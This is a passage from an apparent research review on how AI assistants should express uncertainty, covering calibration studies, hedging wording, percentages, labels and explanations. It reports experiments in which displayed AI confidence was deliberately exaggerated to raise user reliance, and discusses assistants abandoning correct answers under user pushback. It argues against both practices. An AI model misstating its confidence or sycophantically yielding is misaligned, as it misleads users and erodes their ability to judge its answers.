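*Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* (Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou, 2022) tested this idea on four tasks: dating paintings, recognising cities from photographs, spotting sarcasm, and guessing someone's income level from census data. Each task had 32 questions with two possible answers. Participants marked their answer and confidence on a sliding scale, saw the advice on the same scale, and could then move their mark. The "AI" advice was the average response of earlier participants and was fairly well calibrated, with a calibration error of 0.074.

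The researchers first collected about 7,900 responses from 246 people, who changed their answers about half the time. They used these to train two small neural networks, one to predict whether a person would react to the advice and one to predict how far they would move. Then they searched for the change in displayed confidence that would make people's predicted final answers best. The change worked on the log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p):

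displayed log-odds = α × original log-odds + β

If α and β are both 1, advice at 60 percent confidence appears as 80 percent, and advice at 90 percent appears as 96 percent. The displayed figure never falls below 73 percent. The fitted version also had a large β, so it displayed even low-confidence advice with fairly high confidence, but it never changed which answer the advice favoured.

In a new experiment with 50 people per task, a random half saw the AI's exaggerated confidence, which improved their final accuracy on nearly all the tasks. In a repeat with British participants, also 50 per task, the gain was 8.5 percentage points for paintings and 1.7 for cities. Across both countries, the improvement was statistically significant.

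Exaggerating the AI's confidence helped in these tasks because the advice was more accurate than the people receiving it. On the painting questions, for instance, the advice was right 90 percent of the time, while people alone managed 64 percent. Almost anything that makes people follow such advice more will raise their accuracy, but exaggerated confidence will lower it when the user knows more than the AI. Vodrahalli and colleagues say that their method can mislead users and isn't suitable for practical use. They wanted to show that developers should consider how people respond to confidence.

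### Why calibration may not be enough

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) proved in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* that perfectly calibrated AI confidence can leave a sensible user unable to make the best decisions. A sensible user here is one who never becomes less willing to act when her own confidence or the AI's goes up.

Suppose the buyer looks at many boilers and predicts whether each will pass inspection. She either expects a pass or doubts it, and the assistant gives the boiler either a 40 or a 60 percent chance of passing. All four combinations are equally common, and the table shows how often boilers pass in each.

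| | Assistant says 40 percent | Assistant says 60 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer doubts it will pass | 10 percent pass | 80 percent pass |
| Buyer expects it to pass | 70 percent pass | 40 percent pass |

The assistant is perfectly calibrated, since the columns average 40 and 60 percent. The buyer's judgment has some value too, because boilers pass 55 percent of the time when she expects it and 45 percent when she doesn't. But when both are optimistic, the boiler usually fails. Maybe both give too much weight to a new casing that hides an old burner.

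She would be right most often, 75 percent of the time, if she predicted a pass only in the cells with 70 and 80 percent. But when she expects a pass, she would then have to predict one if the assistant says 40 percent and a failure if it says 60, a rule nobody would guess from the numbers. If she treats higher confidence as a stronger sign of a pass, she can be right at most 70 percent of the time.

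Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez's remedy is "human-aligned" calibration. Confidence has this property if it is calibrated and if a rise in either party's confidence never goes with a lower chance of the outcome. A developer can produce it in three steps:

1. Ask users how confident they are before they see the AI's estimate.
2. Sort past cases by the user's confidence and then by the AI's.
3. Replace the AI's figure in each group with the rate at which the outcome occurred there.

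In the boiler example, the assistant would now say 10, 80, 70 or 40 percent, depending on what the buyer had told it, and she could safely follow that number. Unlike exaggeration, this correction makes the stated confidence more informative while keeping it true.

They later tested the idea in a card game with 703 participants (*Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, 2025). In each of 24 rounds, players saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and bet on whether a card drawn from the pile would be red or black. They then saw the AI's estimate and could change their bet. The AI was designed to be calibrated in every round, but the researchers varied how well its confidence aligned with the players' by biasing which cards the players saw.

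After a worse first bet, players in the two groups with good alignment switched to the better colour at least 15 percentage points more often than players in the poorly aligned group. But these groups differed in the evidence players saw, which a developer can't usually change. The fairer test was a fourth group, for whom the researchers corrected the AI's confidence using data from 302 other players. This correction raised the share of best bets by only about 2 percentage points, and there was only weak evidence that it helped players who had started with the worse bet.

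The theory also doesn't fully explain the larger effect. The best result a sensible player could have achieved was almost the same in every group, so the poorly aligned players can't have done worse mainly because the numbers made good play impossible. They may have found it harder to learn when to trust the AI. Realignment looks honest and mildly useful, but it requires a first answer from each user and enough past cases at every confidence level.

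### Objections to shifting confidence

An assistant that says "I'm 96 percent sure" when its estimate is 90 percent misinforms the user about its confidence, even if the average user then makes better decisions. Exaggerating also breaks the rule in Claude's constitution against conveying more or less confidence than the model has. A developer could disclose that the figure is inflated, but a user who knows this can adjust it back down.

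An adjustment tuned to people who discount advice will mislead users who take the displayed confidence at face value. Suppose an uncaught error costs such a user £200 and a check costs £10, so she checks any answer below 95 percent. If an answer has a 90 percent chance of being right and the assistant displays that figure, she checks it. If the assistant displays 96 percent, she skips the check and loses an average of £20 instead of £10. Vodrahalli and colleagues applied one formula to everyone, and losses of this kind may not be visible in the averages they reported.

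The right adjustment also depends on the aim. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) reports an experiment in which understating an AI's confidence helped people. The 300 participants estimated the probability that images of white blood cells showed blasts, immature cells that can be a sign of cancer. They judged 100 images with feedback on the right answer, then 100 with an AI's prediction shown after each judgment, and then took a test alone. One group saw the AI's original probabilities, which were too cautious given that it was right about 94 percent of the time. A second group saw probabilities corrected to be well calibrated, and a third saw only "blast" or "non-blast".

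At the start, people in all three groups gave probabilities that were far too extreme. Among those who had seen the cautious AI, the average squared gap between stated probability and the actual frequency of blasts fell from 0.063 to 0.041 in the final test. It hardly changed in the other groups. Accuracy rose by 3 or 4 points in every group, with no reliable difference between them. The people who had seen the cautious AI had apparently become more cautious overall without learning which cells were hard to classify. This fits the earlier finding that users drift towards an AI's general level of confidence.

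Exaggerating the AI's confidence helped people follow good advice in one experiment, and understating it improved their unaided calibration in another, so no single adjustment can do both. The white-cell study lasted one session and used one task. Its authors want the true figure to remain available and any altered version to be openly labelled as a teaching aid.

Users can also adapt to exaggerated confidence. Someone who finds that answers marked 96 percent are right only 90 percent of the time will start reading 96 as 90. The developer would then have to exaggerate further to get the same effect, which would mislead newcomers even more. Jaquiery's simulated agents, described earlier, learned over generations to discount advice because some advisors exaggerated. Vodrahalli and colleagues assumed that people's behaviour stayed fixed, and their participants got no feedback on individual questions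 as they answered, so they had little chance to notice the exaggeration.

These objections seem strong enough to rule out hidden adjustments in an assistant that people use repeatedly. If users give a calibrated figure too little weight, the developer can show them the assistant's record or tell them plainly that a check isn't worth their time.

### When the user disagrees

An assistant can state its confidence well at first and then abandon it when the user objects. If the buyer replies to the £2,600 estimate with "The loft was insulated last year", she has given new evidence about the assumption behind it, and the assistant should lower its estimate to about £2,000 and explain why. She might instead reply "That can't be right, it's far too much", perhaps for a good reason or perhaps just because she hoped for a lower bill.

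An assistant can use Bayes' rule to work out how much to lower its confidence when a user objects without giving a reason. Suppose the assistant was 90 percent sure of its answer, or odds of 9 to 1. If similar users object to 60 percent of wrong answers and 30 percent of right ones, an objection halves the odds to 4.5 to 1, or about 82 percent. If the user would object to any high confidence figure, whether the answer was right or wrong, the objection carries no information and the assistant should remain 90 percent sure. In either case, repeating the same objection more angrily adds no evidence.

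Giving way to users' objections can do a lot of damage even when users are fairly good at spotting errors. Out of 100 answers, 90 of them right, these users would object to 27 right answers and 6 wrong ones. An assistant that always gave way would abandon those 27 right answers to correct at most 6 wrong ones, and its accuracy would fall from 90 percent to 69 percent at best. Users would also lose a source of independent judgment, because an assistant that always agrees with them in the end can't tell them when they are wrong.

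OpenAI wants its models to act as "a firm sounding board" for users' ideas instead of handing out praise. In one example, a user calls an accurate definition of the US electoral college "kind of bad" and asks for an opinion. The model should say that the definition is accurate and suggest what a longer one could add. It would break the guideline by calling the definition perfect or by inventing faults to match the user's view. In another example, a user insists that the Earth is flat. The model replies, without softening the claim, that the scientific consensus is that it isn't, and adds that it isn't there to persuade anyone. It doesn't keep arguing with a user who has lost interest.

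Developers can measure this behaviour by challenging a model's answers. They should measure how often it abandons correct answers, and how far its stated confidence falls, when a user says only "I don't think that's right". They should also measure how often it fixes wrong answers when a user corrects it with real evidence. Both tests are needed because a model that never changes its answers or its confidence would score perfectly on the first. If the buyer objects without giving a reason, a good reply would keep the £2,600 figure, repeat that it assumes an uninsulated loft, and ask why the buyer thinks it is too high.

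## Words, numbers or labels

An assistant with a doubt worth mentioning can express it in words ("I'm not sure, but" or "it's not clear, but"), as a percentage, or with a label such as "low confidence". It can also leave the doubt out and make a plain statement. Even when these forms rest on the same estimate, they may lead the user to different conclusions about what is uncertain and what to do about it.

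### First-person and impersonal hedges

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, tested two kinds of hedge on 404 people in the United States. Each person answered eight hard yes-or-no medical questions and could use any source they liked. One group had no AI, and the other three saw answers from a fictional search engine. The researchers adapted these answers from real ones by Microsoft's Copilot in Bing, and four of the eight were wrong.

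One of these three groups saw only plain answers, which began with "Yes" or "No". For the other two, the researchers picked half the answers at random and replaced only the opening word of each with a hedge. One group's hedges were in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems to me") and the other's were impersonal ("It's not clear, but it seems like").

| | No AI | Plain answers | First-person hedges | Impersonal hedges |
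|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI (percent) | 58.4 | 80.9 | 74.8 | 77.6 |
| Final answer correct (percent) | 74.2 | 63.9 | 72.8 | 67.9 |
| Confidence in the AI's answers (1 to 5) | – | 3.95 | 3.66 | 3.80 |
| Willingness to use the system (1 to 5) | – | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 |

First-person hedges lowered agreement by about 6 points and raised accuracy by about 9, and both changes were statistically significant. Impersonal hedges also lowered agreement and raised accuracy, but the changes were about half as large and not significant. The two hedged groups did not differ reliably on either measure. So there is good evidence from this experiment that first-person hedges worked better than no hedges, but little evidence that they worked better than impersonal ones.

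People who kept reading "I'm not sure" were clearly less willing to use the system than the other group, and one complained that it was "very non-committal". An assistant that hedged fewer than half its answers would presumably put people off less.

An exploratory analysis separated the questions the AI got right from those it got wrong. The table gives the percentage of correct final answers.

| | AI right | AI wrong |
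|---|---|---|
| No AI | 77.9 | 64.7 |
| Plain answers only | 88.5 | 33.0 |
| First-person group, answers without a hedge | 92.2 | 43.6 |
| First-person group, answers with a hedge | 89.2 | 52.0 |
| Impersonal group, answers without a hedge | 94.8 | 32.8 |
| Impersonal group, answers with a hedge | 83.1 | 48.0 |

Much overreliance remained even when the AI hedged. People who saw only plain answers accepted 67 percent of the wrong ones, while people who saw a first-person hedge before a wrong answer accepted it 48 percent of the time. People without AI got the same questions wrong 35 percent of the time, so the hedge removed roughly three fifths of the errors that the wrong answers added.

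The impersonal hedge had the larger effect on the answers it was attached to. The first-person hedge seems to have made people warier of the whole system, since they also caught more of the wrong answers that had no hedge. This general caution was useful here because the AI was right only half the time and people did better without the AI's help.

In the first-person group, hedging a right answer lowered accuracy by 3.0 points, and hedging a wrong one raised it by 8.4. If people kept reacting this way, random hedging would do more harm than good once the AI was right more than 74 percent of the time. For impersonal hedges, the threshold is about 57 percent. These figures are rough, but current assistants are well above both thresholds on most everyday questions, so their hedges have to fall mainly on wrong answers to do more good than harm.

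Kim and colleagues also asked the 186 people in the hedged groups why they thought the system expressed uncertainty. Most said it could not answer that question, for example because it had found conflicting information. A few thought its makers wanted to avoid liability or make it seem more human, which would be reasons to ignore the hedge.

The wording affected what people thought the problem was. About 21 percent of the first-person group blamed the AI's limits, compared with 7 percent of the impersonal group. The impersonal group more often thought that the question was hard or that the available information was poor (52 percent, compared with 41 percent).

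An assistant can word its doubt to show whether someone else could resolve it. If it hasn't seen a home buyer's loft, it should write "I don't know whether the loft is insulated", because someone else can find out. For the price of gas in eight years, "nobody knows" is better, because "I'm not sure" might lead the buyer to look for a source that is sure.

### What "85 percent" means to users

A percentage looks more exact than a hedge, but users don't agree on what it measures. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed eight regular AI users aged 16 to 29 about mock-ups of a medical chatbot. In one version, the chatbot showed 85 percent confidence in one answer and 30 percent in another. The interviewees gave several accounts of what such figures meant:

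- the chance that the answer was right
- the share of the answer that was accurate
- the share of the answer that came from the source it cited

One interviewee also took high confidence to mean that the system had already checked the answer, and said, "So I wouldn't need to do that". Several people switched from one explanation to another during the interview.

Users should respond differently to each reading. Suppose the house buyer gets an answer that makes ten claims and is marked "85 percent". If the figure is the chance that the whole answer is right, all ten claims are probably fine. If it is the share of claims that are accurate, one or two are wrong and she should look for them. If it measures agreement with a source, the answer could match the source perfectly and still be wrong because the source is wrong.

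Most of the interviewees still preferred percentages to "high" and "low" labels because numbers seemed more precise, though some found percentages vague without an explanation of how the system calculated them. For simple questions, interviewees tended to think a label was enough. The study interviewed eight young people, so it can't show how common each reading of a percentage is, only that a percentage given without explanation can be read in all of these ways.

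Warren and colleagues then surveyed 1,000 American adults who used AI at least once a month. For health advice, 79 percent thought it important to know when a chatbot was not confident, compared with 59 percent for everyday needs such as recipes. But asking the chatbot for its confidence was one of the least common ways of checking an answer, less common than looking online or reading the sources. Few users will therefore see a confidence estimate if they have to ask for it.

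### Comparing labels, percentages and wording

In the experiment that followed, 5,151 people each looked at one screenshot of a chatbot's answer for at least 30 seconds. The question was about caring for a snake plant, the acceleration of a block, or the dose of a blood-pressure drug, and the answer was either right or wrong. The wrong answer about the drug gave a starting dose five times too high.

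Some participants saw no indicator, and some saw only source icons. The others saw high or low confidence shown in one of four ways: a text label, a more prominent bubble, a percentage (85% or 30%), or source icons with a phrase such as "Plant experts agree". The researchers varied confidence separately from correctness, so high-confidence answers were no more likely to be right.

On a five-point scale, participants rated the accuracy of high-confidence answers at 3.77 on average and low-confidence answers at 3.62. The difference is statistically reliable but only about a sixth of a standard deviation, which is small given that the indicator changed from 85 to 30 percent. Right answers also averaged 3.77 and wrong ones 3.62, so the indicator's level affected the ratings about as much as correctness did. A wrong answer marked as low-confidence could evidently still look fairly accurate.

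The differences between the forms were also small. No two forms differed reliably in how accurate the answers seemed. Text labels earned the most trust and percentages the least, but the difference was only 0.13 standard deviations. That comparison pools the high and low versions, so it can't show which form people understood best. A good form would widen the gap between ratings of high-confidence and low-confidence answers, and none of the four reliably did so.

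Once participants learned whether the answer was right, the form of the indicator no longer had a reliable effect on trust, but they trusted right answers nearly two standard deviations more than wrong ones. Trust fell by an average of 0.57 points after high-confidence answers and 0.41 after low-confidence ones. Warren and colleagues suggest that people judge a confident error especially harshly, as Sah and colleagues found with human advisors. But high-confidence answers also started with higher ratings, which may explain some of the larger fall.

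Participants in the experiment gave ratings but did not have to choose between looking up the dose and accepting it, and they lost nothing by trusting a bad answer. An indicator that barely changes a rating might still prompt someone to check before taking a pill, or it might have no effect on someone in a hurry.

One of the low-confidence texts was also implausible. On the acceleration problem, which takes one division to solve, the chatbot warned that there might be "disagreement in the math world". A reader who knows some physics would recognise this as nonsense, but it may have misled others about the subject, because the only real doubt was whether the chatbot had done the calculation correctly.

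In a medical experiment by Villavicencio and colleagues, people who saw the AI's uncertainty as a percentage for the whole answer agreed with 77 percent of its right answers and 55 percent of its wrong ones. Their pattern of agreement and their confidence in the AI's answers did not differ reliably from those of people who were shown no uncertainty.

But the model generated those percentages itself, and Kumaran found that such self-ratings can be a poor guide to accuracy. The result is therefore better evidence about the effect of showing weak estimates than about percentages as a format.

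### Plain and emphatic statements

*Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou, 2025) reports that people rely on plain statements, which have no marker of confidence, even more than on emphatic ones. This is in line with earlier English-language research by Kaitlyn Zhou and colleagues. A developer might wrongly assume that a plain statement ranks between "I think it's" and "It's definitely".

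Participants in the study saw hard geography questions, such as "What is the capital of Kiribati?", with only the opening words of an AI's reply. They then chose whether to rely on the reply or look up the answer. Since they never saw the AI's answer, they could react only to the question and the wording. Averaged over the languages tested, they relied on replies with emphatic openings about 65 percent of the time.

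Perhaps readers take a plain "The answer is" as settled fact, while "I'm 100 percent sure" reminds them that someone might doubt it. Whatever the reason, a developer can make an assistant's answers sound less certain only by adding expressions of doubt, not by deleting every "definitely."

When an assistant hedges only some of its answers, users may also take the absence of a hedge as a guarantee. One participant in Kim and colleagues' experiment described clicking on links when the AI seemed unsure and otherwise assuming that it was mostly right. That habit is sensible if the assistant hedges reliably, but in this experiment half of the plain answers were wrong on average.

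### Hedges in other languages

Rathi and colleagues recruited 45 bilingual speakers for each of French, German and Japanese, and gave each person 30 questions in English and 30 in the other language. Comparing the same people in two languages removes many differences between national groups. Participants relied on emphatic openings 66 percent of the time in English, 55 percent in French, 62 percent in German and 79 percent in Japanese.

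Readers also relied more on answers with hedged openings in Japanese than in English. Japanese speakers routinely use expressions like "I think" and "maybe", so a hedge may come across as ordinary politeness. The AI models also hedged more in Japanese. When the researchers prompted GPT-4o to include a marker of confidence, 59 percent of its Japanese markers were weak, while nearly all its English ones were moderate or strong. The extra hedging didn't protect Japanese readers, because they gave each hedge less weight.

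The researchers estimated how often users would accept a confident error by multiplying users' reliance on emphatic answers by the share of those answers that were wrong. About 15 percent of GPT-4o's emphatic answers were wrong, as were about half of the smallest model's. Those models date from 2024, so the error rates are out of date, but a developer can use the same method with a current model's error rate to see how differences in reliance affect the number of errors users accept. At equal error rates, the reliance figures above imply that Japanese users would accept about 19 percent more confident errors than English users.

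A developer can't just tune hedges in English and translate them. French and German hedges had about the same effect as English ones, but Japanese hedges did not. The translated text wouldn't reveal this difference, so someone has to test the hedges in each language with its own speakers.

### How likely is "likely"?

Readers of the same language also differ over individual words. According to *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026), more than half a century of research has found that people attach widely varying numbers to the same probability words. The paper also reports that people's interpretations of "very likely", "likely", "possible", "unlikely" and "very unlikely" overlap enough for these five expressions to serve as a standard scale in medicine and intelligence work. People apparently agree roughly on where these words belong, but not on the exact numbers.

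Whether a word like "likely" is precise enough depends on the decision. If it is worthwhile for the house buyer to check the AI's answer only when its chance of being right is below 80 percent, she will check if she takes "likely" to mean 65 percent but not if she takes it to mean 85 percent. If an error would be so serious that it is worth checking any answer with less than a 99 percent chance of being right, she will check either way.

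People also disagree about how much confidence a phrase expresses. Rathi and colleagues had three native or advanced speakers per language sort a model's phrases into weak, moderate and strong. Their agreement, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.45 in English and 0.26 in Mandarin. They mostly agreed on which phrases were weak but disagreed on where moderate ended and strong began. An assistant can count on readers to notice when it expresses doubt, but not to tell "pretty sure" from "very sure".

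People are less precise when they translate negative wording into numbers. "The boiler is likely to pass" is therefore clearer than "the boiler is unlikely to fail", even if the writer means the same probability by both.

Language models are also unreliable at interpreting words like "likely". They translate them into numbers much as people do, but the number shifts depending on whether the model already treats the statement as true. A developer who wants "likely" to mean the same thing every time should have a program choose the word from a tested estimate, using a few well-separated levels. Writing the number beside the word, as in "likely (about 70 percent)", removes most of the remaining doubt about which level is meant.

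### A moderate amount of doubt

In *Confronting verbalized uncertainty* (2025), Xu, Song and Lee had 156 participants play Codenames, a game in which players guess words from short clues, with simulated help from a language model. The model's wording conveyed high, medium or low uncertainty. Medium uncertainty produced the best results for trust, satisfaction and performance, whether or not the help was accurate.

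Advice in a guessing game is nearly always a guess, so a moderate hedge fits the task, and sounding very sure or very unsure looks odd. Medium uncertainty also did best at every level of accuracy, so its advantage can't have come from helping people recognise good advice. These results don't show that an assistant should always sound moderately unsure. Xu and colleagues recommend putting accuracy first, especially for hard tasks or weak models.

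### Conversational wording as a default

OpenAI's Model Spec recommends conversational expressions of uncertainty over percentages. This is a guideline, the level of instruction that is easiest to override, so context alone can override it. If a user asks for odds or is clearly filling in a spreadsheet of risks, the model can give a number without any change to its instructions.

For ordinary chat, the evidence mostly supports using words by default. In Kim and colleagues' study, hedges changed what people did, while in Villavicencio and colleagues' study, percentages had no clear effect on agreement or accuracy. Warren and colleagues found that percentages did not convey high and low confidence better than words in their experiment, and their interviewees misread the percentages in ways that could discourage checking. When a model makes up a number on request, the number also makes what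 may be a guess look precise, whereas "I think" doesn't imply that anything was measured.

But conversational wording has drawbacks that the default doesn't account for. The same words can convey different levels of confidence to different readers and in different languages, and they can't distinguish 90 percent from 97, which matters when an error has serious consequences. They can also make the advisor look weak. Gaertig and Simmons found that people thought less of advisors who said they were "not sure" but did not mind numerical probabilities, and Kim and colleagues found that first-person hedges made people less willing to use the system.

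No experiment described here gave people the same well-calibrated estimates in words and in percentages and then compared their decisions, so the choice between them is partly a judgement. A reasonable policy is to use words by default and add a number when the estimate has passed a test and the user's decision depends on it. For quantities, a range such as "£2,200 to £3,000" is conversational enough for anyone, but the assistant should also say how often the true figure falls inside such ranges.

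### One answer in three forms

Suppose the house buyer describes the boiler and asks whether it will pass its next inspection. The assistant replies, "Yes, it will pass. This is a reliable model and it has been serviced every year." In tests on similar questions, the assistant's answers were right about 70 percent of the time, so this reply is overconfident. It could have expressed the doubt in words, as a number or with a label.

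The assistant can use a **first-person hedge**, such as "I'm not sure, but I think it will pass. The model is reliable, but I can't tell from your description whether the flue is sound." This shows the buyer that the doubt comes from the limits of what the assistant knows, and that a heating engineer could settle it. It also gives her something specific to ask about, and the assistant could write it without any test results. But "I think" might mean 55 percent or 90 percent to her, and if the assistant opens half its answers this way, she may stop using it.

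The assistant could give **a percentage**: "There's about a 70 percent chance that it will pass. In tests, about seven in ten of my answers to questions like this were right." The user can then work out that a £30 inspection is worth paying for if a wrong answer would cost her more than £100, since 0.3 × £100 = £30. The second quoted sentence keeps her from thinking that 70 percent of the answer is accurate or that the assistant has already checked it. But she learns nothing about the flue, and the assistant can't honestly write either sentence unless someone has tested it on such questions.

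**A label** gives the assistant's confidence as one of three levels, as in "It will probably pass. Confidence: medium." If she is also asking about the roof, the wiring and the drains, she can scan the labels and start with whatever is marked "low". Three levels also need less test data than exact percentages. But she can't tell from the label why this answer was rated "medium", and she won't know what "medium" means unless the assistant adds that 60 to 80 percent of its answers with this label turn out to be right.

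## Giving reasons, sources and alternatives

If an assistant tells a house buyer that the boiler has a 70 percent chance of passing its inspection, she knows how much to rely on the answer but not whether it is wrong. She has to check it to find out. The assistant can help by giving its reasons, its sources, the case for a different answer, or a note of what it did not look at, although some of these also make wrong answers more persuasive.

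### When an explanation makes checking easier

Suppose a user asks an assistant whether 8,051 is prime. If the assistant just answers "no", the user may need 23 divisions to confirm it. If it adds that 83 × 97 = 8,051, the user can confirm the answer with one multiplication. If the assistant wrongly said that 8,053, which is prime, equals 83 × 97, the same multiplication would expose the mistake. A correct "yes" about 8,053 is harder to support, because no single multiplication can show that a number is prime.

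*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok, 2023) argues that explanations are useful only to the extent that they let people verify an answer. On this view, AI explanations have often failed to improve decisions because the answers in most tasks are hard to check, whatever form the explanation takes.

An explanation can make an AI's answer quicker to check, and by the earlier rule the user should then check more often. Suppose an error would cost her £200 and working out the answer herself would take £40 worth of her time. She should do so only when the AI's answer has less than an 80 percent chance of being right. If an explanation cuts checking to £4 worth of her time, she should check any answer with less than a 98 percent chance of being right. An explanation that only sounds reasonable still leaves her with £40 worth of work, and may persuade her that she doesn't need to check.

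The assistant's two paragraphs about solid walls and boiler efficiency were unhelpful in this way because they would apply to almost any old house. If it had said it was assuming an uninsulated loft and a 1990s boiler, the buyer could have checked both assumptions against the seller's documents.

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2022) tested this reasoning in five experiments in which 731 people solved mazes with a simulated AI. When the mazes took more effort, and following an explanation was easy by comparison, people who saw explanations overrelied on the AI less than people who saw only its answers.

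The reasons an assistant gives may have little to do with how it reached its answer. In the doctoral thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, Sun (2026) warns that an explanation can be readable and persuasive without matching the model's decision process. An assistant that factors 8,051 as 83 × 97 is right however it found the factors, but the mismatch matters if users take an explanation as a record of careful work. In a preliminary study for *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, 16 people thought aloud while answering questions with ChatGPT, and nine treated its explanations as at least partly showing how it had reached its answers.

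### Explanations of visual puzzles

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared several kinds of support in three experiments with science and engineering students. In the first, 27 students solved up to 16 visual puzzles by picking the missing panel of a pattern from eight options. They first answered alone, then could revise their answer after seeing the AI's, and again after seeing an explanation. The explanation was either a few lines of text from Claude 3.7 Sonnet or a heatmap from a specialised image model, highlighting the parts of the puzzle that most affected the model's choice.

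| | Alone | After the AI's answer | After the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct (percent) | 37.0 | 49.8 | 48.8 |
| Confidence (1 to 5) | 3.66 | 3.61 | 3.81 |

The AI's answer made the students more accurate but no more confident. The explanation then raised their confidence slightly without improving their accuracy or helping them catch the AI's errors. On puzzles where the AI contradicted a student's first answer and was wrong, students were right 34 percent of the time both before and after the explanation.

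The researchers told students that the AI was right about 76 percent of the time. But their figures imply that it was right in only 108 of the 206 cases where it contradicted a student's first answer. So students had less to gain from following it than the 76 percent suggests.

The students had already answered twice by the time the explanation appeared, so they may have been reluctant to change again. The second experiment avoided this by showing everything at once. Its 100 students were split into five groups of 20 and given ten hard puzzles. One group had no AI, and another saw only the AI's answers. The other three saw the answers with either a text explanation, a heatmap or the model's probabilities for all the options. The researchers chose the puzzles so that the AI got six of the ten right.

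Students without AI got 24.6 percent right, and the four groups with AI got between 53.5 and 60.5 percent. The differences among those four were not statistically significant. Students with text explanations corrected 16 percent of the AI's wrong answers, compared with 38 percent for students with probabilities, but this gap was also not quite statistically significant. Different models had produced the explanations and the probabilities, so the format might not have caused the gap.

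A student who copied every AI answer would have scored 60 percent, about as well as the best group. Cohen and colleagues calculated that the best group would have scored 69.5 percent if its students had accepted the AI's answer when its top option was well ahead of the runner-up, and otherwise kept their own. This calculation was done afterwards on the same responses, so the rule still needs to be tested on new people.

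### Explanations of logic questions

In the third experiment, 80 students (20 per group) received ten LSAT logic questions with answers from ChatGPT-5. The AI was again right on six of the ten.

| What students saw | Correct overall (percent) | Accepted the AI's right answers (percent) | Corrected the AI's wrong answers (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 48.5 | 62.5 | 27.5 |
| Answer and AI explanation | 72.5 | 89.2 | 47.5 |
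| Answer and expert's explanation | 55.5 | 68.3 | 36.2 |
| Answer and probabilities | 47.0 | 55.0 | 35.0 |

Students shown the AI's explanations were 24 points more accurate than those shown only its answers, and they were the only group to beat the AI's own accuracy of 60 percent. They were better both at accepting right answers and at correcting wrong ones, whereas warnings and hedges usually improve one and worsen the other.

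This fits the idea that an explanation helps when it is easy to check. A reader can compare each step of a verbal argument with the passage in the question, but has to translate a verbal description of shapes back into a picture. But the puzzles and the logic questions also used different models, and the explanations differed in quality. On the logic questions, ChatGPT-5 often gave very high probabilities even to wrong answers, which made its probabilities a poor guide. The experiments can't separate the effects of these differences.

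Students with the best explanations still left more than half of the AI's errors uncorrected. Some may have noticed an error but failed to correct it, because they also had to find the right answer among the other options.

These figures also show how accurate an AI can be before its users would do better to copy its answers. Students who saw the AI's explanations rejected 10.8 percent of its right answers and corrected 47.5 percent of its wrong ones. If those rates stayed the same, using their own judgement would score better than copying the AI only if it was right less than about 81 percent of the time. For students who saw only the AI's answer, the limit would be about 42 percent. Users of a more accurate assistant would have to reject fewer of its right answers to gain from their own judgement.

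The groups were so small that only large differences are convincing. Each group's correction rate is based on 80 responses, so the true rate could easily be 11 points above or below the measured 47.5 percent. The researchers did not calculate beforehand how many students they needed. The lack of significant differences on the puzzles is therefore weak evidence that the formats work equally well. The 24-point gain on the logic questions is much less likely to be due to chance, though it comes from ten questions and students at one university.

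### Explanations, sources and contradictions

A reader can't check an obscure fact by following an argument. For the main experiment in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues chose 12 factual questions that fewer than half of people could answer in a pilot test. One asked whether the lungs or the skin contain a higher percentage of water. They had 308 American adults each answer eight of the questions with a fictional chatbot that was wrong half the time. The chatbot gave its answers alone, with a paragraph of explanation, with three links to sources, or with both. The sources were real and mostly accurate, even when the chatbot's answer was wrong.

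| What came with the answer | Correct when the AI was right (percent) | Correct when the AI was wrong (percent) | Likely to ask a follow-up question when the AI was wrong (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2 | 21.8 | 65.3 |
| Explanation | 78.2 | 17.2 | 27.6 |
| Sources | 73.4 | 31.8 | 47.1 |
| Both | 79.9 | 23.1 | 25.6 |

Explanations made people follow the AI more whether it was right or wrong, while sources made them follow it more when it was right and less when it was wrong. Explanations also made people much less likely to want to ask more questions. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026), a review of 18 studies, suggests that sources make answers easier to check, while explanations can satisfy readers without making the answer easier to judge.

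Users caught the most errors when they were given sources alone. But at the rates in the table, giving both sources and an explanation produces more correct answers overall once the AI is right more than about 57 percent of the time. Giving both also did better than an explanation alone, whether the AI was right or wrong. The evidence therefore favours adding sources to explanations, but a developer who adds explanations to sources should expect users to accept more of the AI's errors.

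An explanation can also reveal that an answer is wrong by contradicting it. One question asked whether more than two thirds of South America's people live in Brazil. The chatbot answered yes, then put Brazil's population at about 213 million and the continent's at about 430 million, which is roughly half. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained a contradiction like this. People accepted those answers 69.7 percent of the time, compared with 83.3 percent for wrong answers with consistent explanations.

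Most people accepted answers that they could have refuted with quick arithmetic. The contradictions arose by chance on three questions, so something else about those questions may account for part of the difference. As the researchers suggest, a program could look for contradictions and highlight them. But if a newer model writes more consistent explanations without getting more answers right, its users will lose one of their few clues that an answer is wrong.

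### Explaining the doubt

Explanations usually support the answer, but an assistant could instead explain why it is unsure. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compares these two kinds of explanation in an experiment that also appears in Sun's thesis. The researchers asked 208 people to assess an AI's verdicts, half of them wrong, on eight claims from fact-checking websites.

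For each claim, participants saw a verdict of true or false and the AI's certainty as a percentage. They could click to reveal the two documents behind the verdict. One group also saw an explanation of the verdict, another saw an explanation of the AI's certainty, and a third saw a sentence that only restated the verdict and percentage. They had five minutes to choose between using the verdict and doing more research.

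| Explanation | Used right verdicts (percent) | Used wrong verdicts (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| Of the verdict | 76.1 | 39.5 |
| Of the uncertainty | 71.4 | 32.1 |
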